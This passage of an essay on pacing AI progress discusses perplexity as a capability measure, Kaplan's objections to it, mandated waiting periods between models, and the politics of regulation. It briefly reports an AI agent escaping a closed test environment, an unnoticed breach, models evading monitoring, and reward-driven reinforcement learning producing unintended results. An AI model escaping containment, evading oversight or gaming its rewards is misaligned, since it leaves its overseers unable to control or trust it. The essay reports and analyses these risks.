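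They suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, as the yardstick. Pachocki (2026) had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large amount of data. To predict the last figure in a worked sum, for example, a model more or less has to do the sum.

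Before each token of a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next one. Perplexity combines the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

- p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on.
- n is the number of tokens in the text.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would score 1, but no model can reach that on ordinary text because writers are not fully predictable.

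OpenAI reports its models' loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on its own internal source code. A lower loss is better. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and about 0.876 for GPT-4.5, from 2025. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.4 while the models became much more useful.

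The perplexity scale has no human reference point, so it is hard to use as a limit on how far AI may exceed people. Somebody would have to work out what an AI with a loss of 0.80 could do that the best engineer couldn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Altman and Brockman partly avoid the problem by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, which can be tested directly. But the limit then depends mostly on the monitoring test, and perplexity serves mainly as a warning that a test is due.

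### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Loss misses everything a model learns after its first stage of training. In that stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the next, reinforcement learning, it tries to solve problems and gets a reward for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's index of overall ability:

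| Model | Loss after pretraining | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any model with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the capability index. Loss also failed to track capability across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, though their losses were nearly identical.

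Kaplan's second objection is that companies can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. If the test consists of code, for instance, a company could make the model look weaker than it is by leaving much of the code out of pretraining and teaching it to program afterwards. His third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain ability because a model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways nobody intended.

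The first objection is especially serious if the purpose is to measure the speed of progress. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, AI went from poor results in competition mathematics to a gold medal. A regulator who tracked only perplexity would have concluded that progress had stopped.

Loss has become more informative since then. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Loss fell substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and fell further with OpenAI's next internal model. Mowshowitz takes this as further evidence that progress is accelerating. Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

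Nobody can yet use the scores to compare companies, because each company tests its models on its own code and may divide text into tokens differently. Only the slopes of the curves are comparable. An independent body could fix part of this by giving every company the same secret text, but the scores still wouldn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

Anthropic wants several measures instead of one, covering overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. It already publishes some related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange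 suggests.

### Making the passage longer

If AI will cross the range of human ability quickly, people can either prepare safeguards beforehand or slow the crossing. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that governments or companies could agree to limit how much AI's capability grows each year. If the human range were three doublings wide, a limit of one doubling a year would make the crossing take at least three years, even if AI could improve itself much faster. But this requires an agreed unit of capability, and the dispute over perplexity shows that agreement is far off. Computing power is easier to measure, but limiting it wouldn't limit gains from better software.

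More people in the industry have since asked for ways to slow down. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. Constantin mentions the letter among the forerunners of OpenAI's proposal.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

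The wait would set a minimum generation time, which Ord showed to be crucial for an explosion. Suppose that each new model is twice as capable as the last, that the first takes four months to build, and that each later model takes half as long as the one before. The wait comes after each model except the last.

| Doublings | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 months | 11 months | 13 months |
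| 5 | 8 months | 16 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 8 months | 26 months | 35 months |

Without a wait, the last five doublings take about a week in total. With a 90-day wait they take fifteen months. The rule has much less effect on steady progress. If every model takes four months to build, a 90-day wait stretches ten doublings from 40 months to 67. The rule therefore delays progress most when acceleration is greatest, and a government could adopt it without first predicting whether there will be an explosion.

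These figures overstate the delay, because staff could use the older model to keep developing the next one during the wait. A company might also release five modest upgrades in a row and argue that none was "much stronger". The wait would add only six months to the first three doublings, which cross the human range. That would be ample time to notice a breach like the one OpenAI missed for two weeks, but not much time to invent a new way of controlling machines if the existing ones prove inadequate.

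Any such rule needs other developers to follow it. In 2023 OpenAI argued that because superintelligence was getting cheaper to build and more groups were trying, stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every leading developer to agree on a pace. OpenAI says that in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". A company can evidently pause on its own for a while, but the competitive disadvantage makes a long pause unlikely.

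The think tank RAND treats the feasibility of restraint as one of five large unknowns in its strategy for the US government. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its options, which range from a verified worldwide moratorium to leaving safety to the market. In a more coercive version, the United States would halt its own most advanced work and be prepared to destroy foreign programmes. RAND recommends funding work now that keeps the options open, such as developing technology to verify agreements. Clark compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. RAND's advice is more urgent if AI stays at human level only briefly, because verification technology has to exist before a treaty can rely on it.

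### Who benefits from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. The charge fits the plan's compulsory assessments and resident evaluators better than its waiting period. The assessments and evaluators would cost a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars very little, but could keep a small competitor out of the market. The waiting period would hurt the leader most, because rivals could catch up while the strongest new model went unused. OpenAI's 2023 proposal exempted models below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits, which would protect small developers if legislators set the threshold high enough.

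In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes the broader accusation that talk of superintelligence serves the companies that build AI. He says it justifies enormous investment, presents their executives as reluctant guardians of humanity, and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm monitors. He adds that since the mid-20th century, people have predicted human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is close enough to attract money but far enough off to postpone accountability.

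The companies' own requests give this some support. In November 2025 OpenAI wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" for most uses of today's AI and reserved its more ambitious proposals for superintelligence. Good's and Vinge's forecasts also fit the pattern of dates always set a few decades ahead. But a motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, when there was no AI industry to profit from it, and the bill to ban superintelligence comes from two fierce opponents of the companies.

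O'Sullivan's argument is also difficult to test, because it fits both companies that resist regulation and companies that ask for it. A better test is whether companies accept burdens they could avoid. Sanders' office says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards did not keep up with their models, and that none had taken "meaningful steps" to honour the promise by early September 2026. OpenAI's pause later that month is evidence to the contrary, though OpenAI itself decided when to begin it.
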